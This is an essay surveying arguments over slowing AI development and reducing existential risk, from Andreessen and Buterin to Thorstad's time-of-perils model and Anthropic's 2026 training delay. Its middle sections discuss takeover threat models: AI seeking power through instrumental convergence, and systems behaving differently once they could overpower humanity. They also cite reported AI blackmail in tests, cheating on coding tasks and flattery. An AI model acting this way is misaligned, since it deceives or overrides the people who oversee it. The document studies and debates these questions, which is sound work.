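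| Buterin | Deliberate choices about what to build | Serious enough to justify emergency powers | Liability, and a pause if necessary | Clean air, early detection and open vaccines |

Allies of progress studies now favour a programme similar to Buterin's. In August 2025 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published *The Launch Sequence*, a set of proposed projects to prepare for advanced AI. One would use AI to rewrite old software that is easy to hack, and another would look for new pathogens by sequencing all the genetic material in samples such as wastewater.

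Some advocates may resist any attempt to slow AI for political reasons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggested in *The Dial of Progress* (2023) that they see public opinion as a single dial, and so believe that a victory for caution about AI would also make it harder to build houses and nuclear reactors. One reader replied that this is no reason to support human-level AI if slowing it a little makes a good outcome more likely.

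### Does slowing down cost lives?

The strongest moral claim in Andreessen's manifesto is that any slowdown of AI "will cost lives", and that the preventable deaths it causes are "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) objected that he ignores the lives AI could end.

Delaying a technology can cause deaths. Andreessen's main example is nuclear power, which he thinks the precautionary principle held back. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths, mostly by reducing air pollution, so building more reactors would probably have saved more lives. But delay can also save lives. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until its maker supplied better evidence. The drug caused severe birth defects in at least 10,000 babies,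 nearly all of them in other countries.

Most nuclear reactors turned out to be safe, and thalidomide turned out to be harmful. Nobody knows yet whether future AI will be safe, so a fair assessment has to include the chance of disaster.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent one death in ten. Delaying it by a year would then cost six million lives, while extinction would cost the lives of all eight billion people on Earth. The delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by

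6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.075 percentage points.

If AI could prevent every death, the figure would be 0.75 percentage points.

Whether a pause would achieve that depends on how large the risk is. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%. If a one-year pause removed a tenth of that risk, it would save about one million lives on average and lose six million, so Andreessen would be right to oppose it. The concerned group put the chance at 20%. On that estimate, the same pause would save 160 million lives on average, and Andreessen would be terribly wrong to oppose it. He therefore can't argue from the lives lost to delay without addressing how likely extinction is.

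This calculation is crude. Most people who die in any year are old, so counting years of life would favour the pause, unless AI also cured ageing. A pause might do nothing to reduce the risk, or might increase it if only the careful companies complied. A pause also might not delay medicine much. Fortune asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine, and a limit on the largest general-purpose models could leave the software that hospitals use to read scans unaffected.

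A delay could also set back defences against other disasters. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* points out that an AI able to design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against all such viruses, and that a ban would prevent both. However, the calculation leaves out future generations, who matter a great deal in the expected-value case for reducing existential risk.

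### Where safety came from

Crawford is right that most everyday dangers have shrunk as societies have advanced, but we can't tell from that whether growth or regulation reduced them. American roads are a useful test because the records go back a century. In 1921 about 24 people died per 100 million vehicle miles. The figure had fallen to 5.5 by 1966, when Congress first told the federal government to set safety standards for cars, and to about 1.1 by 2019.

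Road deaths per mile fell by more than three-quarters before the federal standards and by another four-fifths afterwards. Richer societies could afford better cars, roads and hospitals in both periods. But driving licences, traffic lights and speed limits arrived in the first period, so economic growth alone didn't cause even the earlier decline.

The seat belt shows how invention and regulation can depend on each other. Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed the modern three-point belt in 1959. The United States required belts in new cars from 1968, yet in the early 1980s only about one American in seven wore one. States began requiring people to wear them in 1984, and about nine in ten now do.

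Crawford's history of industrial accidents, *How Factories Were Made Safe* (2021), gives the law a large role. In the nineteenth century an injured American worker usually had to sue, and usually lost. From 1911, states adopted compensation schemes that made employers pay for injuries regardless of who was at fault. This gave employers a reason to put guards on their machines, without governments having to design them. Persuasion likewise judges that the most successful approaches have combined clear government standards with procedures that cost businesses little. Even Pinker's examples of global dangers that the world has dealt with, atmospheric nuclear tests and the ozone hole, involved treaties.

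These methods are less suited to preventing extinction. Road engineers and factory owners learned from thousands of separate accidents, but nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone. The threat of a lawsuit is also weak when the damage could exceed everything a company owns, or leave nobody alive to sue. As a partial answer, Buterin proposes making more people liable, including the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to do catastrophic harm. Owners of laboratories and data centres would then have a strong reason to improve security before an attack. This could prevent some disasters, but only if courts and insurers take the possibility seriously in advance.

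### Can defence keep up with attack?

Defensive acceleration works only if defenders can stay ahead, and their chances differ between technologies. Air filtration is one of the best cases because it works even against airborne germs that nobody has identified. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If filters halve that to 1.5, the outbreak will shrink once masks and staying at home prevent just over a third of the remaining infections.

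Vaccines are harder. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but the public couldn't get it until December, because testing and manufacturing took most of the year. Buterin's 2042 scenario requires testing and manufacturing to take weeks, and better design software alone won't make them that fast.

Defences also fail when people don't use them. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry attack exploited that flaw on more than 200,000 computers whose owners had not installed the fix, including many in British hospitals. A defender has to find and protect every machine because an attacker needs only one that is unprotected.

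Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a technology that favours attackers. Eighty years after their invention, the United States has 44 ground-based interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles, and Russia has roughly 1,700 deployed strategic warheads. Deterrence and treaties have done far more than missile defences to prevent a nuclear war. If a future technology favours attackers as heavily, building defences faster won't be enough.

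Supporters of defence also disagree with biosecurity experts about who should have powerful AI. Naam (2026) argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* that broad access lets ordinary organizations secure their own systems and stops any one group from gaining too much power. But the biosecurity experts whom Williams and colleagues surveyed thought that keeping the most capable models closed, together with other measures, could remove most of the added risk of an epidemic. The same open model could help a hospital defend its computers and help someone make a biological virus. Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that a model alone could pose a serious risk of extinction, so his support for openness also depends on an estimate of the risk.

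### What changed as AI advanced

Buterin has changed his proposals the most. In his 2023 essay, he proposed no specific way to slow down dangerous AI. Critics in AI safety then told him that good defences might take half a century to build, while superintelligence might be only a few years away. He found this the most compelling objection to the essay.

By January 2025 Buterin supported legal liability for harm that AI causes. If he became convinced that stronger measures were necessary, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies signed a new approval every week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so no country could quietly exempt its own army. He considers this only a way to gain time, since a laptop can probably do what a supercomputer could five years earlier.

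Buterin still doesn't trust a central authority, though. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that in a December 2026 essay he opposed a plan for a supposedly safe company to gain a decisive lead in AI. He prefers defences spread across many institutions, open access to models and international oversight.

Pinker still considers the risk of extinction from AI exaggerated, but he now worries about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家* ("Harvard psychologist"), a Chinese news report from September 2026, describes his open letter to Scott Alexander, who had challenged him to a debate. Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and didn't expect companies to release them so recklessly. Alexander puts the risk of extinction at 20% and wants international agreements to slow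 AI down.

Alexander's reply, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, lists occasions since 2019 when Pinker doubted that AI would improve much, shortly before it did. Pinker objects that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep growing until it exceeds ours. Alexander answers that a cruise ship is bigger than a person even though "size" is also a vague word, and cites research in which one general factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' test scores.

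Pinker's record is a good reason to distrust his sense of where AI's abilities will stop. It is less relevant to his claim that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. The usual reply to that claim is instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI could seek power because power is useful for most goals, even if it doesn't value power for its own sake.

Deutsch has said less about recent models. In September 2025 he told Sam Altman that he would accept an AI as generally intelligent if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen to work on that problem. Such an AI probably wouldn't frighten him, because he holds that AIs are dangerous only to the extent that humans are, though that comparison is less reassuring if an AI could copy itself a million times.

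Andreessen's firm, a16z, has stood by the manifesto. In January 2026 it reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast about the manifesto. The firm's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a debate between Buterin and the accelerationist Guillaume Verdon, appeared alongside an episode called "The Case Against an AI Pause".

Tyler Cowen asks people who expect catastrophe why they don't bet against the stock market. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, an October 2026 podcast, Shapira says "Cowen has me" on interest rates. A bet on extinction is useless because nobody could collect the winnings. But people who expected to die soon would have little reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract lenders. Ordinary rates therefore suggest that most investors don't expect the end soon.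 Such rates are also consistent with a 1% risk, which would barely affect anyone's savings, and investors may be wrong.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has great hopes for AI and shares some of Pinker's irritation with people who predict doom. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he complains that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people discussing AI risk used the language of religion and science fiction, and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable, and that by 2025 politicians had come to focus too much on AI's opportunities. Later in 2026 he called for AI development to slow down, with a caveat about competition from China.

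## The argument for deliberate action

Amodei's call to slow down rests on a line of argument that is older than modern AI. Its conclusion is that people should deliberately reduce existential risk, whatever mood they are in. It has five premises:

1. An existential catastrophe would be irreversible.
2. The probability of one is not negligible.
3. Trial and error can't protect people when the first error is final.
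4. Deliberate action can lower the risk.
5. Markets and habit won't lower it enough.

### A duty to the future

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave the argument its moral starting point. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1973), he wrote that all earlier ethics had assumed the human condition was fixed and people's actions had a short reach. Nothing a medieval miller did, for example, could end the species. Jonas thought modern technology had changed this, so people now had a duty to find out what their inventions might do in the distant future. *A Reading of the conception of man in Hans Jonas' works* (2004) gives the rule he proposed in a later book, to act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life".

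Jonas also thought that when a technology could be ruinous, people should give more weight to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of hope. He called this the "heuristics of fear". He wrote that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming" (quoted in *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Claremont Review of Books). He thought it would be unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards just because things had turned out fairly well. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas’s Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear’*, notes that scholars generally see Jonas's work as the foundation of the precautionary principle.

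A rule that favours the worst forecast can't guide a choice when every option could end in catastrophe. For example, someone might fear both that AI will kill everyone and that an engineered plague will do so if nobody has AI to stop it. Jonas's critics have also accused him of eco-authoritarianism, because he wrote that halting an ecological crisis might require a benign tyranny and a "noble lie". Dinneen defends him by reading these passages as warnings, meant to frighten people into changing by choice before someone forces them to. That may clear Jonas of wanting a tyrant, but readers can't infer much about the danger from his warnings if he would issue them for their useful effects.

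### How final and how likely

People disagree about how much would be lost if humanity went extinct, though few dispute that extinction would be irreversible. Bostrom counts all the people who could have lived in the future, but some philosophers hold that nobody is harmed by never being born. On their view, extinction would be bad because it would kill eight billion people, and the missing generations would add nothing to the loss.

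In support of the second premise, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. He puts the chance of one from AI at one in ten, and from all natural causes together at only one in 10,000. He warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. If they were all three times too high, the total would still be about one in 18. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project put the risk from AI at 0.12%. Even that would mean almost ten million expected deaths if the catastrophe killed everyone.

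### One try

Bostrom argued in 2002 that people can't deal with existential risks by waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the most extreme version of this premise. They write that engineers can test their methods and correct their mistakes only before an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone. After that, any attempt it made to do so would succeed, so the methods have to work "on the first try".

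Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, deny that there will be a sharp line between before and after. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, so they have a stake in the answer. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool, but not powerful enough to take over the world. They argue that AI systems will pass through a similar middle range, in which they can resist control in some situations but not others, and that developers will be able to watch them and fix what goes wrong. OpenAI's models became far more obedient this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5, without a single breakthrough.

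This is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to become all-powerful overnight. It is less convincing about faults that appear only when a system has a real chance of overpowering humanity. A bank can learn a lot about a clerk by trusting him with the petty cash, but he may behave differently once he has the keys to the vault. All the evidence from GPT-1 to GPT-5 comes from systems that could not have overpowered humanity.

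In *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Konstantinou questions why an AI would want so much power. He thinks the book uses instrumental convergence to argue that an AI would seek some power, then wrongly concludes that it would seek as much as possible. His own wish to cross the street doesn't compel him to conquer the city, even if conquering it would make crossing slightly easier. A defender could answer that a person has many other wishes and neighbours who could stop him, while a superintelligence might have neither.

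### Could anything refute the book?

Barnett and colleagues' most serious charge is that no evidence could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's case. They say the pair failed to foresee how easy it would be to make chatbots friendly, then dismissed that friendliness as weak evidence because developers train chatbots until they sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

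The book's online appendix does offer some evidence, listing six kinds of bad behaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to "alien drives", including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are all human vices. One reader of their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the drives don't have to be alien, because a selfish human with superhuman abilities would be dangerous too.

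The charge is fair when applied to the book's final claim, because a test that confirmed it would kill everyone. But researchers can test many of the steps that lead to that claim, such as whether AI systems pursue goals that nobody gave them, and whether a fix still works once a system becomes more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares would have a stronger case if they said in advance which results would lower their estimate of the risk. The concerned participants in the eight-week project did say how far particular findings would move their estimates, so the charge doesn't apply to high risk estimates in general.

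Both sides could cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as support. Yudkowsky and Soares could say that a model pursued success in a way nobody had intended, while Barnett and colleagues could say that a model in the middle range misbehaved where its developers could see and correct it. It would be more informative to know whether such incidents become rarer or more serious as models improve.

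Barnett and colleagues also compare the book to theology, because it reasons at length about an immensely powerful being that doesn't exist. They are criticizing its method of argument, not the psychology of its authors or the people who believe it.

### Actions that backfire

People who try to reduce a risk can increase it. Konstantinou recounts that in 2010 Yudkowsky, who was already worried about AI, introduced two founders of the AI company DeepMind to Peter Thiel. Thiel put in $2.25 million and became the company's first major investor. Altman later wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI.

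Governments might also regulate AI badly, which is partly why Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are not certain that slowing AI down would do more good than harm. They recommend measures that would have few downsides or be useful even if the danger never appeared, such as giving governments a clearer view of how far companies have automated AI research. The risk of bad regulation is a reason to choose actions carefully, but some actions do work. The treaties on atmospheric nuclear tests and on the ozone layer reduced real dangers.

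Believing that doom is very likely makes it harder to choose carefully. Konstantinou worries that someone who is nearly sure of extinction could justify almost anything to prevent it. Yudkowsky has proposed destroying data centres that violate a worldwide ban, even at the risk of nuclear war, and Bostrom has suggested that constant surveillance of everyone might be the only way to control some technologies. But the five premises don't support every measure that might prevent extinction. A nuclear war or a permanent police state could itself be an existential catastrophe, so anyone weighing the risks of AI has to weigh those risks too.

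### Why not leave it to the market?

Preventing extinction is a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they helped pay for it. Bostrom therefore expects markets to supply too little of it. Governments have the same problem on a larger scale. No country has a fifth of the world's population, so a government that cares only about its own citizens will ignore more than four-fifths of the benefit and hope that other countries pay. Ord complains that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophes.

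AI company employees who signed the open letter of July 2026 described a similar trap. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints the text, which had 1,224 signatures. The letter says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown in case the world needs one, but it does not ask for the slowdown itself.

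Competition can also make companies safer. Amodei describes a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers also push companies to fix faults they notice, such as a model that deletes their files, but they have less influence over a fault that nobody would notice until it was too late. Amodei doesn't think competition is enough. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes his view that nobody should trust "self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

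### Hope as a premise

A cheerful person can accept all five premises. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which wants the United States and China to temporarily pause the most advanced AI research. In Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, he says his group are "not exactly de-growthers" and that avoiding the risks is the way to enjoy the abundance AI could bring. Amodei likewise wrote in January 2026 that he believed deeply in humanity's ability to prevail.

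A fatalist has to reject the fourth premise, that deliberate action can lower the risk. Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments do, so it is a mistake to think of building it as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He thinks the right choices could make the risk very small. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this without explaining why he believes it. Both reject fatalism but disagree about how much careful engineering can achieve.

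### How a high risk can weaken the case

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) shows that reducing existential risk is not always more valuable when the risk is higher, though most people assume it is. The paper starts from a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In this model, every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*, and nothing has any value after extinction.

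Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* but leave the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and all the later ones that humanity can expect. The gain is therefore

*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

Cutting the risk by a given proportion is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth raises the chance of survival from 80% to 82%. Survival is worth 5*v*, so the gain is 0.1*v*. If the risk is 2%, the same proportional cut raises the chance of survival only from 98% to 98.2%, but survival is worth 50*v* because humanity would probably last much longer, so the gain is again 0.1*v*.

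The case for reducing risk is even weaker for pessimists if the cut is a fixed number of percentage points. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point gains 0.5*v* when the risk is 2% but only 0.05*v* when it is 20%. Similarly, curing a patient of one disease achieves less if the patient is likely to die of another soon afterwards.

More favorable assumptions don't help pessimists much. If each century were better than the last by a fixed amount, cutting this century's risk by 10% would gain 0.5*v* at a constant risk of 20% per century, compared with 50*v* at 0.2%. If all centuries were instead equally valuable, cutting the risk in every century by 10% would gain only about 0.56*v* from a starting risk of 20%.

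A gain of 0.1*v* is still enormous, since it is a tenth of the value of everything that happens to humanity in a century. Thorstad argues against the stronger claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than causes such as fighting poverty. Some people make that claim even for tiny reductions in risk. In this model, lowering the risk by one trillionth gains one trillionth of a century's value, and lifting several people out of poverty might well be worth more.

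The result changes if the risk is high only for now. Suppose it is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth still raises the chance of survival from 80% to 82%, but survival is now worth about 1,000*v*. The gain is 20*v*, or 200 times as much as before. In this case, a higher estimate of the present risk makes action more valuable, as most people would expect.

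The time of perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. The table uses Thorstad's formula to show the gain from cutting this century's risk by 10%, depending on how long the perils last and how safe the world becomes afterwards. In the table, the risk during the perils is 20% per century.

| Length of the perils | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
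|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2*v* | 20*v* | 200*v* |
| 2 centuries | 1.6*v* | 16*v* | 160*v* |
| 5 centuries | 0.9*v* | 8.3*v* | 82*v* |
| 10 centuries | 0.4*v* | 2.8*v* | 27*v* |
| 20 centuries | 0.1*v* | 0.4*v* | 3*v* |

The argument that existential risk is overwhelmingly important because of the distant future depends on optimism about that future. Someone who expects technology to become ever more dangerous has less reason to act for the sake of later centuries than someone who thinks the risk will soon fall.

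The expected gain can be large even if a person isn't confident in that optimism. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the perils will last one century and leave a risk of 0.1%, and a 90% chance that the risk will stay at 20% forever. The expected gain from the same cut is then about 2.1*v*, some 20 times the gain if the risk were certain to stay at 20%.

### Will the danger pass?

The astronomer Carl Sagan, who named the time of perils, imagined that many planets produce civilizations able to destroy themselves. In his account, some civilizations limit what people may do with their knowledge and survive, while others perish. Sagan thought humanity's problem was that it had become powerful without becoming wise. Ord hopes that humanity will mature as a person does, by becoming more patient, prudent and united.

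Thorstad finds this too vague. Pessimists think risk is high because new technology is so destructive, but later technology will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. They need to explain why protection will catch up. Greater unity would have a limited effect. If a country with 5% of the world's people joined a world government, its leaders would have 20 times as many people to protect, but he thinks this would reduce risk by far less than is needed.

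Another hope is to settle other planets. Sagan shared it, and Elon Musk has used it to argue for a colony on Mars. A colony would protect humanity from an asteroid, but natural disasters make up a tiny part of Ord's one-in-six estimate. Thorstad thinks an engineered disease that killed everyone on Earth would probably reach Mars too, and he doubts that a few colonists could hold out against a superintelligence. Colonies around distant stars would be safer because travel between them takes years, but humanity is many thousands of years from building them.

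Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI could end the time of perils, because it raises too many questions for one paper. The omission is large, because this is the obvious argument for someone whose main worry is AI. A trustworthy superintelligence might detect engineered viruses early and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival, so that making AI trustworthy would solve most of the other problems. It might also give its owners permanent control over everyone else. Konstantinou fears this more than an AI that nobody controls, and if the owners ruled badly enough, their rule would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

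### Growth and safety

Some economists think pollution rises as a poor country gets richer, then falls once people are rich enough to pay for clean air, a pattern known as the environmental Kuznets curve. In a 2020 working paper, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that existential risk could follow the same curve, rising at first and then falling as people get richer.

In Aschenbrenner's model, one part of the economy produces consumption, *C*, and another produces safety, *H*. The risk at any time is proportional to

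*C*^ε ÷ *H*^β,

where the constants ε and β determine how strongly each one affects it. As people get richer, another gadget adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose by dying. It then makes sense to move workers and research from consumption to safety. Risk may keep rising for several centuries first. But unless consumption adds to risk much more strongly than safety reduces it, risk eventually falls towards zero, and humanity has a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

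The model builds on *Life and Growth* (2016), in which the Stanford economist Charles Jones studied a choice between faster growth and saving lives. In that paper too, as people get richer, they may care more about living longer than about consuming more.

Thorstad calls Aschenbrenner's model probably the best argument for a time of perils, but he has several doubts. AI and engineered viruses are dangerous because of advances in technology, not because people consume more. Technology meant for safety can also be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth can push one towards it. The model also assumes that the world spends the ideal amount on safety, but countries usually leave others to pay for public goods.

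Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell developed the idea further in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), in which risk depends on the level of technology. They argue that faster progress usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe will ever happen, even if it raises the risk in the short run. Each level of technology brings some risk each year, so faster progress reduces the number of years spent at dangerous levels. Richer people are also willing to give up more consumption for safety. They say the conclusion can fail if governments choose bad policies or if speed itself adds to the danger.

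AI may be such an exception. Nuclear weapons are dangerous every year they exist, so reaching a safer world sooner helps. But the danger Yudkowsky and Soares describe comes from building a superintelligence at all, and hurrying would only leave less time to prepare.

Jones applied similar economics to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). Suppose AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. If every doubling of income is worth the same to people, they should use the AI for about 40 years and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster, they should stop after four or five years, with a risk of about 4%. People who agree about the dangers of AI could therefore disagree about whether to use it because they value wealth differently.

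### People alive now

A person who rejects the time of perils can still want to reduce existential risk for the sake of people alive today. Thorstad accepts that some measures may be worth their cost for this reason alone, as Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have argued.

Jones makes a version of this argument in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). US government agencies typically value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the American economy produces per person in a year. In most versions of Jones's model, the best policy is to spend at least 1% of national income every year on reducing the risk from AI, even with no weight placed on future generations.

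A higher risk estimate does strengthen this case. Cutting a 20% risk by a given proportion saves, on average, ten times as many people alive today as cutting a 2% risk by the same proportion. The benefit to them doesn't depend on whether the twenty-third century will be safe. The fourth premise is again the weak point, because the money is well spent only if somebody knows how to use it to reduce the risk.

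### The training delay of 2026

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

On 30 November he announced a much shorter delay, of at least six weeks. Anthropic would begin pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model in January instead of November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions. No particular incident had prompted the decision, and Amodei said the delay would last longer if the company was not satisfied by January.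 He called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*), though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. One likely reason the delay is so short is that Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the model can benefit from better methods when training starts. The estimate comes from a forecasting model, and nobody has observed the effect.

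Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable. Lifland's group expects this wait to have more effect if the company keeps it up throughout the period of fastest progress, in which case it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The group estimates that such a law would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model.

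These figures support the fifth premise. Anthropic risks falling six weeks behind its competitors, while the rest of the world gains two or three days. But the figures don't measure safety. If Anthropic's staff use the six weeks to fix a serious weakness, the delay could be worth far more than the days gained.

Outsiders will find that hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the training begin. It adds that in October, before its shares went on sale, Anthropic had already told investors that it had delayed a training run by more than a month. This is reason to doubt that the announcement was a new sacrifice, but it doesn't weaken the argument for slowing down.

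Lifland and Amodei disagree about whether to pause AI. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first and that AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would have American companies resume research as slowly as they could without losing.
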